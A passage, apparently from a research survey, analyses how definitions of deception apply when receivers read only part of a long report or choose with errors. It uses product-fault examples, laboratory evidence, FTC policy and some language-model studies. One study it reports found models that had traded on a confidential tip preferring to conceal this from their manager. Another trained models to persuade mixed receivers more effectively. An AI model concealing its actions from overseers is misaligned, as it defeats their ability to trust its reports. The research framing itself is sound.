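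Halpern and Pass give an example in which the usual measure of information fails in the opposite direction. A secret worth $1,000,000 is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change the probability of any possible secret, so its value by the standard calculation is zero, but it makes opening the safe feasible by reducing the combinations to try from 2⁴⁰ to 2²⁰. Halpern and Pass call this the value of computational information. Printing the plain rating next to the twenty numbers would also have zero value by the standard calculation, but it would raise the ten-number buyer's average payoff from 0.2 to 0.8.

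As with the ten-line buyer, the causal definition needs a variable for what the buyer processed. Without it, her policy could include the addition without counting it against her limited computation. If the variable holds only the total of her first ten numbers, she buys every faulty product that has a complex report and none that has a plain one. The seller therefore intends the sale and deceives her.

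The test of her belief also depends on how the fault is presented to her. She would refuse the product if she observed "the rating is 1" but buy it if she observed twenty numbers that add up to 1. These observations are logically equivalent, so a theory that assumes logical omniscience has to treat them as the same. With algorithmic knowledge, we can instead ask what she would have done if her algorithm had returned "Yes" for "the product is faulty".

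### Distrusting a report without adding it up

So far, sellers of sound products have also sent complex reports. If they sent plain ones instead, the buyer could infer a fault just from seeing twenty numbers, as Grossman's buyer infers low quality from silence. She would know about the fault without doing any arithmetic, so the complex report wouldn't deceive her under any of the definitions. Sobel proves more generally that messages never deceive in a separating equilibrium, where the message always reveals the state.

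Whether sellers of sound products will use plain reports depends on what they gain. Suppose every seller of a faulty product sends a complex report and a share *s* of the others do too. At a prior of 0.2, a buyer who adds nothing has a belief in a fault after a complex report of

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*s*)

This is at most 0.25, low enough for her to buy, only if *s* is at least 0.75. If all sellers send complex reports, she buys. A seller of a sound product then makes the sale with either report, so he has no reason to change, and the deception can persist even though he could have been clear. But if more than a quarter of the sellers of sound products switched to plain reports, she would stop buying after complex ones, and the rest would have to switch too to make a sale.

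At a prior of 0.3, she refuses to buy after a complex report even if every seller sends one. Sellers of sound products therefore gain by sending plain reports, and she buys all the sound products and none of the faulty ones. Her payoff is 0.7, the same as the ideal receiver's, even though she does no addition.

Limited computation therefore allows deception only if sellers of sound products also send complex reports or buyers fail to treat complexity as a sign of a bad product. Sellers of sound products may have to send complex reports, since some disclosures are long because the facts are complicated. Jin and colleagues note that the average annual report filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013. An investor who distrusted every long filing could invest in few companies.

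Senders with good news may also choose complexity. In a model by Perez-Richet and Prady, cited by Jin and colleagues, even these senders complicate what they disclose to a certifier, such as a bond rating agency, because this can lead the certifier to lower its standard. In a model by de Clippel and Rozen, the sender's choice of report takes effect only with some probability, so some senders with good news end up with complex reports. This is enough to stop the unravelling even though receivers are rational.

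Buyers may fail to draw the inference because they are credulous and read nothing into the seller's choice of report. But laboratory evidence suggests that many people who expect complex reports to hide bad news still misjudge them.

### Adding numbers in the laboratory

The product example closely resembles Jin and colleagues' experiment, in which senders could have a whole number from 1 to 10 split into as many as twenty numbers that added up to it. Receivers had 60 seconds to guess the total, without paper or a calculator. All 294 subjects in the main sessions played 30 rounds, switching at random between sender and receiver.

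| Numbers in report | Share of reports | Average true number | Average guess | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 43% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| 6–14 | 19% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| 15–20 | 38% | 3.7 | 4.2 | 1.1 |

A quarter of all reports had the full twenty numbers. Senders with a 1 used fifteen or more numbers 73% of the time, compared with 9% for senders with a 10. Complexity was therefore strong evidence of a low number, as in the theory, but senders with middling numbers also often used it, when in theory they should have avoided it. Practice helped only a little. The average error on reports of fifteen or more numbers fell from 1.3 in the first ten rounds to 1.0 in the last ten, while senders with a 1 made their reports longer.

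Receivers seemed to know that complexity was a bad sign. After the game, Jin and colleagues asked them for the average true number behind reports of sixteen to twenty numbers. Their answers averaged 2.5, below the correct figure of 3.6. But when the same people had guessed the true number behind particular reports of this length during the game, their guesses had averaged 4.2, which was too high.

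The researchers attribute this to many receivers trusting their own sums too much. Someone who quickly adds up twenty numbers and gets 7 should suspect a slip, because senders with a 7 seldom send such reports. In the example of the careless buyer, suppose every seller of a faulty product sends a complex report but only one in sixteen of the others does, so that 80% of complex reports come with faulty products. If the buyer gets a total of 10 and allows for her error rate, she puts the probability of a fault at 0.20/0.35 = 0.57 and refuses. If she knows just as much about what sellers do but thinks she never makes mistakes, she puts it at zero and buys.

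Jin and colleagues gave 160 of the subjects a separate test of four sums, each of twenty numbers, to compare this explanation with naivety about senders. Only a third got all four right. The researchers used the results to predict how receivers would misjudge complex reports in the game. The table shows the average guess minus the true number for reports of fifteen or more numbers that receivers answered in time.

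| | True number 1–3 | True number 4–7 | True number 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual guesses | 0.77 | 0.10 | −0.89 |
| Predicted, if receivers know what senders do and how often they themselves slip | 0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| Predicted, with naivety added | 0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Predicted, with overconfidence added | 0.75 | 0.02 | −0.90 |

Accounting for overconfidence improves the predictions far more than accounting for naivety does. This is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers measured both outside the game and didn't adjust them to fit the guesses. But they asked about beliefs only after the game and didn't pay for accurate answers, so some receivers may have been more naive while playing than they later appeared.

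In a further test, seventy subjects did another set of sums after the researchers told them how often each total would occur, with the same bias towards low numbers as in the complex reports. When the answer was 1, they still guessed 0.95 too high, compared with 1.33 in the game. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few subjects the test could easily have missed a benefit from the information. If the explanation is right, teaching consumers that complexity is a bad sign will help the naive ones more than those who overrate their arithmetic.

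Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment in two other forms, both without feedback between rounds. The first had 66 subjects. The second had 68, and its senders could choose only one number or twenty. In both, the average error on the most complex reports was roughly 1.2, about the same as in the main sessions. In a separate experiment by de Clippel and Rozen, senders could make receivers count blue and red balls, and most did. That result supports the finding that senders use complexity strategically, but it is weaker evidence about receivers' mistakes, because rational players would also use complexity in that game.

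The laboratory reports are also classified differently under the different definitions. When the true number was 2, receivers were off by 1.2 on average after a complex report of fifteen or more numbers and by 0.2 after a report of five or fewer. If their guesses reflect their beliefs, the complex reports deceived them by Sobel's standard. Without any report, their best guess would have been 5 or 6, off by at least 3, so the same reports were helpful under tests that use the prior. Complex reports did worse than no report only when the true number was 5 or 6. Receivers were then off by 0.9 to 1.0 on average, but would have been off by 0.5 if they had ignored the report and split their guesses evenly between 5 and 6.

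## Receivers who choose with errors

A buyer can read a whole report, understand that the product is faulty and still buy it because she clicks the wrong button or weighs the loss carelessly. In some economic models, the receiver likewise has correct beliefs but makes errors when choosing. These models come from work on persuasion rather than deception, so the verdicts below and all the figures for the faulty product are new.

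### Quantal response

In the quantal response model, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, the receiver chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β*v*). Here *v* is the action's expected payoff given her belief, and β measures how strongly she responds to differences in payoff. If not buying gives 0 and buying gives *v*, then

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*v*))

At β = 0 she tosses a coin. As β grows, she becomes more and more likely to choose the better action.

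With β = 1, the buyer in the product example buys 73% of the time when she knows the product is sound. After the short report, buying is worth −3 to her, and she still buys with probability 1/(1 + e³) = 0.047. The average loss from such mistakes is limited because she makes larger mistakes less often. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a general bound on this loss. With two actions, the average loss is at most about 0.28/β.

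Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, explain the formula as random noise added to the payoff of each action. The noise may represent either mistakes or differences between people that the model leaves out. In the second case, the 4.7% who buy a faulty product may, for example, want it for spare parts.

The formula for rational inattention also contains exponentials of payoffs but describes a different failure. An inattentive buyer who takes a faulty product thinks it is probably sound, while a quantal response buyer who takes one after the short report knows it is faulty.

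### A seller who allows for mistakes

Feng and colleagues study a sender who commits to a rule for what he reveals, as the prosecutor did, and always wants the receiver to take the same action. If the receiver makes no errors, the sender does best with what they call censorship. He groups all the states in which she would want to act with as many other states as he can while keeping her just willing to act, and reveals the rest. A receiver who makes errors acts only half the time when she is just willing, so the sender gains by including fewer states in which she would not want to act.

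They prove that censorship remains optimal at every β, and that a less rational receiver gets at least as much information as a more rational one. The table applies this to a seller who designs an honest inspection when the prior probability of a fault is 0.3.

| Buyer | Faulty products that the best inspection passes | Share of all products sold | Share sold with the inspection for an error-free buyer | Buyer's average payoff under the best inspection |
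|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 78% | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| β = 5 | 29% | 74% | 47% | 0.42 |
| β = 1 | 0% | 53% | 47% | 0.47 |

The buyer who makes the most mistakes ends up with the highest payoff, because the seller can't rely on her to buy when the odds are nearly even. Each faulty product that passes counts as deception under Sobel's definition, since the seller could have revealed the fault. Her errors therefore reduce deception because fewer faulty products pass, but they don't change the definition.

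The seller may not know β. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rule designed for an error-free receiver still secures at least half of what he could get if he knew β, and that a rule chosen for robustness secures about 90%. Both guarantees require that his payoff depend only on the receiver's action. The 2023 paper proves that if his payoff also depends on the state, no rule can guarantee him any fixed share, even with only two states.

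Errors can also encourage concealment when the seller chooses his report after seeing the product. At a prior of 0.3, sellers of faulty products gain nothing from the long report if a buyer who reads ten lines expects it and makes no errors. If she makes errors with β = 1, she buys 47% of the time after seeing ten clean lines. Sellers then sell 43% of faulty products with the long report and 4.7% with the short one.

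### Actions close to the best

Another model gives no probabilities. It allows the receiver to take any action whose expected payoff is within some tolerance γ of the best one's. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, ask how much this freedom can help or hurt a sender. They assume that each state has a unique best action for the receiver and that each action is best in some state. With payoffs between 0 and 1, his best achievable payoff then changes by at most

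γ / (*p* × Δ)

where *p* is the probability of the least likely state and Δ is the smallest gap in any state between her best action and another. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, *p* is 0.3 and Δ is 1, so a tolerance of 0.03 changes the best conviction rate of 60% by at most ten percentage points. The prosecutor protects himself by implicating slightly fewer innocent defendants, which gives the judge a clear reason to convict.

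In one of Chen and Lin's examples, the sender's payoff falls from 1/2 to 0 without the assumption. The receiver is indifferent in one state and prefers the sender's less favoured action in the other, so she can always take that action.

Finding the sender's best rule also becomes harder. In the standard model, the sender only needs to recommend an action that the receiver is willing to take. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, assume that the receiver takes whichever good-enough action is worst for the sender. In their example with three states and two actions, a sender who only recommends actions gets at most half of what he could get otherwise. His messages may have to distinguish every set of actions that the receiver might consider good enough, which can require *n* × 2^(*n*−1) messages for *n* actions, or 5,120 for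 ten.

Yang and Zhang prove that computing the exact optimum is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Efficient algorithms exist when there are few states or few actions. For the general problem, they give an approximation method whose running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial.

The difficulty of finding the best message affects the evidence for deception more than its definition. Sobel's definition doesn't require the sender to work out which message was best. But the proof behind Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention assumes that the agent always chooses optimally, which a sender facing this difficulty may be unable to do.

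The tolerance model also mixes errors in choice with errors in belief. Chen and Lin show that it covers both quantal response and a receiver who chooses perfectly on a slightly wrong posterior. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022) likewise allows for either misjudged probabilities or a failure to optimise. The cause of the error doesn't matter to a sender who wants to protect his payoff, but it can determine whether a definition classifies the sender's behaviour as deception.

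Suppose every seller prints the same slogan, so it carries no information about whether a product is faulty. A buyer who put the probability of a fault at 0.3 before reading the slogan should still put it at 0.3 afterwards. One buyer lets the slogan lower her estimate to 0.24 and buys. Another keeps her estimate at 0.3 and buys because she tolerates an expected loss of 0.2. Under the belief misalignment definition, the slogan misleads only the first buyer, although the tolerance model can describe both.

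### Verdicts when beliefs are correct

Under quantal response, definitions of deception that depend only on the receiver's beliefs classify cases the same way as before. By those definitions, the long report still doesn't deceive a buyer who reads all of it, even if she buys.

If a definition of deception uses payoffs, its verdict depends on how the message affects her mistakes. If β is 1 after both reports, she loses 0.14 on average either way, and the long report does no damage. If reading 100 lines tires her and halves β, she buys the product 18% of the time even though she knows it is faulty. Her average loss rises to 0.55, so the long report damages her even though it doesn't deceive her.

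Regret should compare the buyer's payoff after the report with her payoff from acting on the prior, using the same choice rule for both. At a prior of 0.3, an error-free buyer acting on the prior would refuse and get 0. Against that baseline, the short report produces a regret of 0.14, so a seller who plainly states the fault counts as deceptive. If the buyer also makes errors when she acts on the prior, she buys 45% of the time and loses 1.35 on average. The short report then produces a regret of −1.21 and counts as helpful.

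Even with a consistent choice rule, more true information can make a receiver worse off. Suppose a buyer with β = 1 knows that a product has a fault, which is equally likely to be mild or severe. Buying gives her a payoff of −3 if the fault is mild and −9 if it is severe. If she learns nothing more, buying is worth −6 on average, so she almost never buys, and her average loss is 0.015. If the seller tells her which fault it is, her average loss rises to 0.072, because she sometimes buys the mildly faulty product. Feng and colleagues also give an example in which a receiver who makes errors prefers less information, which can't happen with an error-free receiver. A payoff test would therefore count a complete and correctly understood disclosure as harmful.

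*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that, in its model of biased belief, persuasion never leaves the receiver with a lower average payoff than she would get without it. Errors in belief therefore needn't make persuasion harmful to her, and a loss of payoff is poor evidence that her beliefs are at fault.

### Mistakes that look like beliefs

Under the causal definition, we infer a receiver's belief from their action, so we may conclude that someone who buys a product by mistake believes it is sound. Whether we do depends on how the error changes, if at all, in the test's hypothetical cases.

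Suppose the seller offers a faulty product with the short report, and the reference policy is to withdraw it from sale. He hopes for the 4.7% of sales that come from mistakes, so he intends them under the definition. If the error reflects a lasting taste, such as a wish for spare parts, a buyer who takes the product would also have taken it if she had observed the fault another way. Her choice therefore fails the test of belief, and the seller does not deceive her.

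If the error is a momentary slip, the buyer may slip in one choice and not in another. Of the buyers who slip after the short report, about 70% would have bought if they had observed that the product was sound and refused if they had observed that it was faulty. Under the test, they count as believing that it is sound, although they have just read that it is faulty. Since one setting is enough, the definition classes a plain, one-line disclosure as deception.

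With the short report as the reference policy, this error disappears as long as β is the same after both reports, because the long report then doesn't increase sales. The error returns for the tired buyer, because the long report raises her purchases of faulty products from 4.7% to 18% and the seller intends the extra sales. If she would have chosen with a clear head after observing the fault directly, the test counts her as believing that the product is sound, though she holds no false belief. The seller has exploited her tiredness, which a rule against manipulation might reasonably forbid.

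### Belief from choice probabilities

One repair is to judge belief by how often the receiver would take an action, not by what she does on one occasion. If the observer knows her payoffs and β, the quantal response formula can be turned round:

belief in a fault = (1 − *v*)/4, where *v* = log(P(buy)/(1 − P(buy)))/β

A purchase probability of 0.047 at β = 1 gives *v* = −3 and a belief of 1, so a buyer who buys by mistake still counts as knowing about the fault. The ten-line buyer at a prior of 0.2 buys 56.6% of the time after ten clean lines, which gives a belief of 0.184. The original test is less precise even without errors, because an error-free purchase shows only that her belief in a fault is at most 0.25.

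The causal definition requires a yes-or-no answer about what the buyer believes, so it needs a cut-off. A natural choice is to say she believes the product is sound if she would buy it more often than not. For an error-free buyer, this agrees with the original test. The table applies both versions to the long report on a faulty product, with a prior of 0.2 and the short report as the reference policy. β is 1 except where the buyer is tired, and regret allows for errors on both sides.

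| Definition | Reads everything | Reads everything, tired by the long report | Reads ten lines, fault missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel, deception | No | No | Yes |
| Sobel, damage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, regret in payoff | No | No | Yes |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, belief misalignment | No | No | Yes |
| Causal definition, original test of belief | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causal definition, belief from choice probabilities | No | No | Yes |

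The entry for regret in the last column changes to "yes" when the buyer makes errors, but the regret is very small. An error-free buyer who misses the fault would buy at the prior and still buys after ten clean lines, so her regret is zero. With errors, the clean lines raise her probability of buying from 0.550 to 0.566, and her regret is 0.05.

The repair depends on measuring β under the conditions in which the buyer chose. An observer who assumed that the tired buyer's β was still 1 would infer a belief of 0.625 and conclude that she was in doubt. He could avoid this error by watching how often she buys products that she knows are sound after reading equally long reports. A rate of 62% would show that β is 0.5. If β is close to zero, she buys about half the time whatever she believes, so he can infer almost nothing about her beliefs from her choices.

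It also takes many choices to estimate a probability, and the verdict no longer depends on a single setting. A single purchase can still be good evidence that the buyer missed a fault. When the ten-line buyer chooses a faulty product with a long report, the chance that she missed the fault is 99%, because she rarely buys after finding one. The repair matters more for audiences who read carefully but occasionally make mistakes.

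The same problem arises in laboratory data, because a receiver's guess is also a choice. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, some of the receivers' errors after complex reports may have come from carelessness. Their errors after the simplest reports were much smaller, which suggests that carelessness unrelated to complexity explains little of the difference. Tiredness or haste caused by the long sums could explain more.

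### Limits on belief and limits on choice

A model of bounded rationality can go directly into a belief-based definition if it gives the receiver a belief about the state after each message. The receiver in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) meets this condition because she has a distorted belief and chooses the best action for it. In quantal response, the receiver's belief is undistorted but she makes errors in choosing an action, so adding it to Sobel's belief-based definition has no effect.

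| Model | What it provides | Use in a definition of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reading, credulity, coarse inference, cursedness, extrapolation | A belief after each message or fragment | Replaces the ideal receiver's belief function |
| Rational inattention | A belief after each signal that the receiver chooses to get | Replaces the belief function, which then varies with her payoffs |
| Trying each action once | A remembered payoff for each action, with no belief about the state | Payoff comparisons only |
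| Costly computation | A program that turns each message into an action | Needs an added account of what she believes before she has the answer |
| Quantal response | Correct beliefs and a probability for each action | Changes payoffs and the sender's incentives, not belief-based verdicts |
| Approximate best response | A set of permitted actions, whether the cause is belief or choice | Changes the sender's incentives; belief-based verdicts need the cause |

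Models from different rows can be combined. The ten-line buyer with β = 1, for example, has one limit on belief and another on choice. Her reading determines what she believes after the long report, and β determines how often the seller profits from it.

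## Whose limits decide the verdict

A seller may think his buyers read every line of a long report when they read only ten. A definition of deception then has to specify whether the buyer who counts is the one he imagines, the one who actually reads the report, or a reasonable one. Published work supports each answer, but none of it discusses the long report, so the verdicts on it here are new. The numerical examples are also new unless credited to a source.

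### Three answers

Sobel judges deception by how the sender believes the receiver interprets messages. If the sender and receiver start from different beliefs about the state, he uses the sender's, and he notes that a sender may then intend to deceive without succeeding.

Other definitions use the receiver's actual limits. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, measure what happens to the listener's own beliefs and payoffs, whatever the speaker expected.

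The US Federal Trade Commission judges deception by the standard of a reasonable consumer. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) says it will act against a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. It doesn't have to show that anyone was misled, and intent is not a listed requirement. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or doctors, the standard is a reasonable member of that group.

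This reasonable consumer has limited attention. The FTC accepts that reasonable people often don't read a whole advertisement and may glance only at the headline, so accurate text lower down may not correct a false impression. It also holds that offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose. A fault stated on one line in a hundred would therefore probably not count as disclosed. The verdict could differ if buyers had to read every line. In one case, the text of an advertisement corrected its headline because people had to read the text to enter the contest it advertised.

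The standard used to be stricter on sellers. According to a textbook chapter, *Chapter 24 Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, a "capacity to deceive" was enough before 1983, and a court of appeals had said the law protected even "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous".

Sobel points out that the verdict depends on whether the reasonable receiver is taken to be credulous or fully rational. Suppose every seller overstates his product's quality by two points. A rational buyer subtracts two and learns the truth, while a credulous buyer overestimates every product, so the claim deceives only the credulous one. The FTC generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but it rejected this defence from a company that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle".

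### Deception as a broken expectation

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, judge the sender by what the receiver expects of him. He deceives her if he departs from his equilibrium strategy and so gives her a different belief from the one she should have had. Deception costs him

*c* × distance between the belief he causes and the belief he should have caused

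They interpret the equilibrium as a social norm and the cost *c* as a conscientious sender's discomfort at breaking it. He can say anything without discomfort if *c* is zero, and is as firmly committed to his strategy as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor if *c* is infinite.

Suppose buyers expect sellers of faulty products to send the short report. A seller who sends the long one deceives a buyer who reads only ten lines. Nine times in ten she misses the fault and becomes certain that the product is sound, and he gains a sale worth 1. On average, her belief in a fault is 0.9 lower than it should be. He therefore follows the norm if *c* is at least 1. The threshold is the same if she reads 99 lines, because his gain and his cost shrink in proportion.

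If buyers expect the long report, sending it deceives nobody under Eilat and Neeman's definition, however little the buyers read. Deception never occurs in equilibrium in their model. They argue that a sender cannot deceive a receiver who doesn't believe him anyway. But the buyer who reads ten lines can expect the long report and still buy nine of every ten faulty products. A practice that hides faults from her stops counting as deception under their definition as soon as it becomes normal. Sobel's definition still applies, because he compares beliefs with the true state.

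### Sellers who misjudge their readers

Every case in the table has a faulty product with a long report, and uses Sobel's comparison with the short report. The cases differ only in whose limits determine the buyer's belief. The reasonable buyer reads ten lines.

| Case | Limits the seller expects | Real limits | Reasonable buyer's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller expects ten lines, buyer reads ten | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
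| Seller expects 100 lines, buyer reads ten | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Seller expects ten lines, buyer reads 100 | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Seller thinks the fault is in bold at the top, but it is on a random line, and the buyer reads ten | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |

Overrating the reader is an easy mistake. Sobel describes Madarász's model of projection bias, in which people assume that others have access to their private information. A seller with this bias knows where the fault is and assumes that buyers will see it too. Software could make a similar mistake. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models overestimate human rationality.

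The seller's view of the buyer excuses him only if he is certain of it. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that the buyer reads just ten lines, he should expect the buyer's belief that there is a fault to average 0.993 after the long report and 1 after the short one. This difference is enough for deception under Sobel's definition.

In the last row, the seller is right about the buyer but wrong about his own document. Once a customer complains, he learns where the fault is, and sending the same report becomes deceptive from his point of view, although nothing has changed for buyers. This makes sense if the verdict is meant to blame him, but less sense if it is meant to decide whether the report needs changing, because buyers lose the same amount either way. The FTC's test suits the second purpose, although what the seller knew can still matter, because the agency presumes that an omission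 was material if he knew or should have known that an ordinary consumer needed the missing information.

A sender's beliefs about the receiver are hard to observe, but an experimenter can vary them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* tested two language models that had traded on a confidential tip and then had to report to a manager. When the prompt said that the manager didn't know about the tip, preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The researchers varied what the manager knew but not how carefully she read, and the size of the effect depended on how they framed the question.

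### An audience of careful and hasty readers

A seller usually writes one report for many readers. Suppose 30% of buyers read all 100 lines and 70% read ten. At a prior of 0.2, if all buyers know that sellers of faulty products send the long report, the average belief in a fault after such a report is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.265 = 0.49

This is well above the prior, so the report informs its audience if we judge by average belief. But 63% of buyers (0.7 × 0.9) miss the fault and buy.

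The table varies the share of careful readers and adds ten-line buyers who wrongly expect faulty products to come with short reports.

| Buyers who read everything | Average belief in a fault, buyers know the strategy | Average belief in a fault, ten-line buyers expect short reports | Buyers who miss the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 70% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 27% |
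| 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9% |

With no careful readers, the mistaken ten-line buyers end up below the prior on average, and the report counts as deceptive. Once more than one buyer in nine reads everything, these careful readers raise the average above the prior and the report no longer counts as deceptive, although they don't help the other buyers, and up to 80% of all buyers still miss the fault.

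Counting the buyers who miss the fault avoids this. The FTC does something close to this when it treats a material practice as deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". It gives no percentage, but 27% would probably be enough, while 0.9% looks more like the "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" for which it does not hold sellers liable. This threshold also gives a more plausible verdict when buyers read 99 lines. Only 1% of them miss the fault, yet Sobel's definition classes the long report as deceptive towards them.

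Counting the buyers who are misled still requires a benchmark. If a buyer knows how sellers behave but reads only ten lines and misses the fault, her beliefs are much less accurate than the short report would have made them, but hardly less accurate than they were before she read anything. The count also depends on who belongs to the audience. If the seller sends the long report only to people who shop on their phones, and they all read ten lines, the share of buyers who miss the fault rises from 63% to 90%.

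### Does every long document deceive someone?

The main objection to taking limits into account is that almost nothing would pass:

1. In any large audience for a long document, someone will miss a line that matters to her.
2. She will then have a less accurate belief than if she had read it.
3. If limits count, a document deceives a reader whenever it leaves her with a less accurate belief than she could have had.

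It follows that every long, true document with many readers deceives someone, so a firm could avoid deception only by saying very little.

The first premise is hard to deny. If 1,000 buyers each read 99 lines of the long report, about ten will miss the fault. The second premise is true of lines that matter, but many lines don't matter. The FTC has accepted fine print for a qualification of limited relevance. It also doesn't call a scrupulously honest claim deceptive just because it may mislead somebody, such as a person who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

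The third premise is the weakest. Under Sobel's definition, a message is deceptive only if it makes the receiver's belief less accurate and the sender had a better message available. The seller whom the law forces to write 100 lines in random order is therefore not deceptive.

This reply works better for one reader than for many. Suppose a medicine has twenty one-line warnings, each warning matters to a different 5% of patients, and patients read only the first ten lines. In any order, half of them miss the warning they need. Each of these patients would have been informed by some other order, so a better message was available for each of them. Sobel's definition, applied to one patient at a time, then classes every possible leaflet as deceptive towards half its readers. Sobel mentions that a sender may deceive only some of several receivers, but he doesn't say how to judge a message that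 helps some at the expense of others.

One way to fix the definition is to call a message deceptive only if another message would have misled a smaller share of the whole audience. Under this definition, the leaflet is not deceptive, since every order misleads half the patients, but the long report on a faulty product is, since the short one would have misled nobody.

The repair doesn't determine how much effort a clearer message can take before it no longer counts as available. The manufacturer, for example, could print twenty leaflets and ask each patient which one she needs. Sobel warns in his slides that restrictions on deception can hurt both sides if disclosure is so costly that it drives firms out of business. The FTC also limits the duty to disclose. It doesn't treat an omission as deceptive merely because the information would have helped, but the omission may still be unfair. Rules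 on home insulation, for instance, require sellers to disclose a standard measure of its performance because buyers had no reasonable way to protect themselves without one. Some of the harm from long documents may be better described as unfairness than as deception.

The intention condition is another reply to the third premise. Under the causal definition, a firm that writes 100 lines only to inform its customers or obey the law does not deceive those who miss something. Most contracts and leaflets therefore do not count as deceptive, even if they could have been clearer.

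It also excludes the seller who never asked whether anyone could find the fault, even though he could have tested the report on a few readers. Mixed motives are another difficulty. Suppose a lawyer recommends the long report and the seller also likes the extra sales it brings. If those sales were guaranteed, he would still follow the lawyer's advice, so Ward and colleagues' behavioural test would not reveal that he wanted the sales. A seller who wants to hide a fault therefore has a reason to find respectable grounds for making the report long.

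### Measured departures from Bayes' rule

Recent experiments show how far people and language models are from the ideal receiver. Most of these experiments show the receiver all the evidence, so they measure inference but not how much people read.

*Fooling Yourself* (2026) sorts participants in a belief-updating experiment by which of four rules best describes them. The first is roughly Bayesian but allows for over- or underreaction. Participants who follow the second update the same way after informative signals but return to a belief of 0.5 after uninformative ones. The other two rules are coarser. A buyer who reads only ten lines of a report, and who returned to 0.5 after ten clean lines, would refuse every product that came with a long report, whether faulty or sound.

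Other results look closer to the ideal. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares people's final beliefs with those that Bayes' rule implies from their own priors and estimates of the evidence. People and two language models all deviated from the rule by statistically significant amounts, but all were broadly accurate. This comparison tests consistency, so a buyer who wrongly expects short reports from the seller would pass, because she reasons correctly from that expectation.

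Larger and more capable language models seem to update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found this pattern in five families of models tested before any fine-tuning. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, where small models chose among three flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. The original model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 69% after training on the user's true choices and to 84% after training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations.

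Even large models are not fully Bayesian. Cheng and colleagues gave six models evidence from historical London trials in three rounds and asked for verdicts. By default, the larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with an approximate Bayesian calculation. But all six convicted more often when the prosecution's evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. The first-round figures, such as 87% and 22% for GPT-5, exaggerate the effect of order because the model had seen different evidence in the two conditions. The final round is a clearer test because the model has seen the same evidence in both conditions by then, so the order should make no difference.

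The same models could also imitate other kinds of receiver. When Cheng and colleagues prompted them with equations for biased updating, the larger models shifted their verdicts in the expected direction, but the smallest did so unreliably. A language model's limits as a receiver therefore depend partly on its instructions, and a result for one prompt may not hold for another.

Receivers can also be too suspicious. *Four Bridges* (2026) examined a game in which an informed agent honestly warned three others about a "death room". Claude Opus 5 voiced scepticism 84% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 65%. Across all models, 44% of the sceptical agents entered the room, compared with 21% of the rest. This doesn't prove that scepticism led them to enter, and some doubt may have been justified, since informed agents in the game are not always honest. But distrust is a problem for definitions that use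 the receiver's real beliefs, because they would class a true warning as deceptive if it made a suspicious receiver more confident that the room was safe.

A single standard receiver can hide such differences. One of the equations that Cheng and colleagues used, Grether's model, raises the prior to a power *a*. At *a* = 1 the buyer follows Bayes' rule, below 1 she gives the prior too little weight, and above 1 too much. If she weighs the evidence correctly, then after ten clean lines at a prior of 0.2 her odds of a fault are

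0.9 × 0.25^*a*

At *a* = 0.5 the buyer's belief in a fault is 0.31 and she refuses, while at *a* = 1.5 it is 0.10 and she buys. In an audience split evenly between the two, the average belief is 0.21, close to the Bayesian buyer's 0.184. Only half of those who miss the fault buy, though all of them would if they acted like the Bayesian buyer. Under the causal definition, only the buyers at *a* = 1.5 are deceived, because the others don't buy. Under Sobel's definition, the long report deceives both groups, because the short report would have made either group certain of the fault.

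Testing a sender only against Bayesian receivers can also miss what the sender can do to other receivers. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade, some against Bayesian receivers only and some against a mixture of receivers. Training on the mixture increased the average change in receivers' beliefs by 2.5% to 12%, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini. To know whether a message deceives a varied audience, an evaluator therefore needs to test it on several kinds of receiver and report the share misled of each kind.
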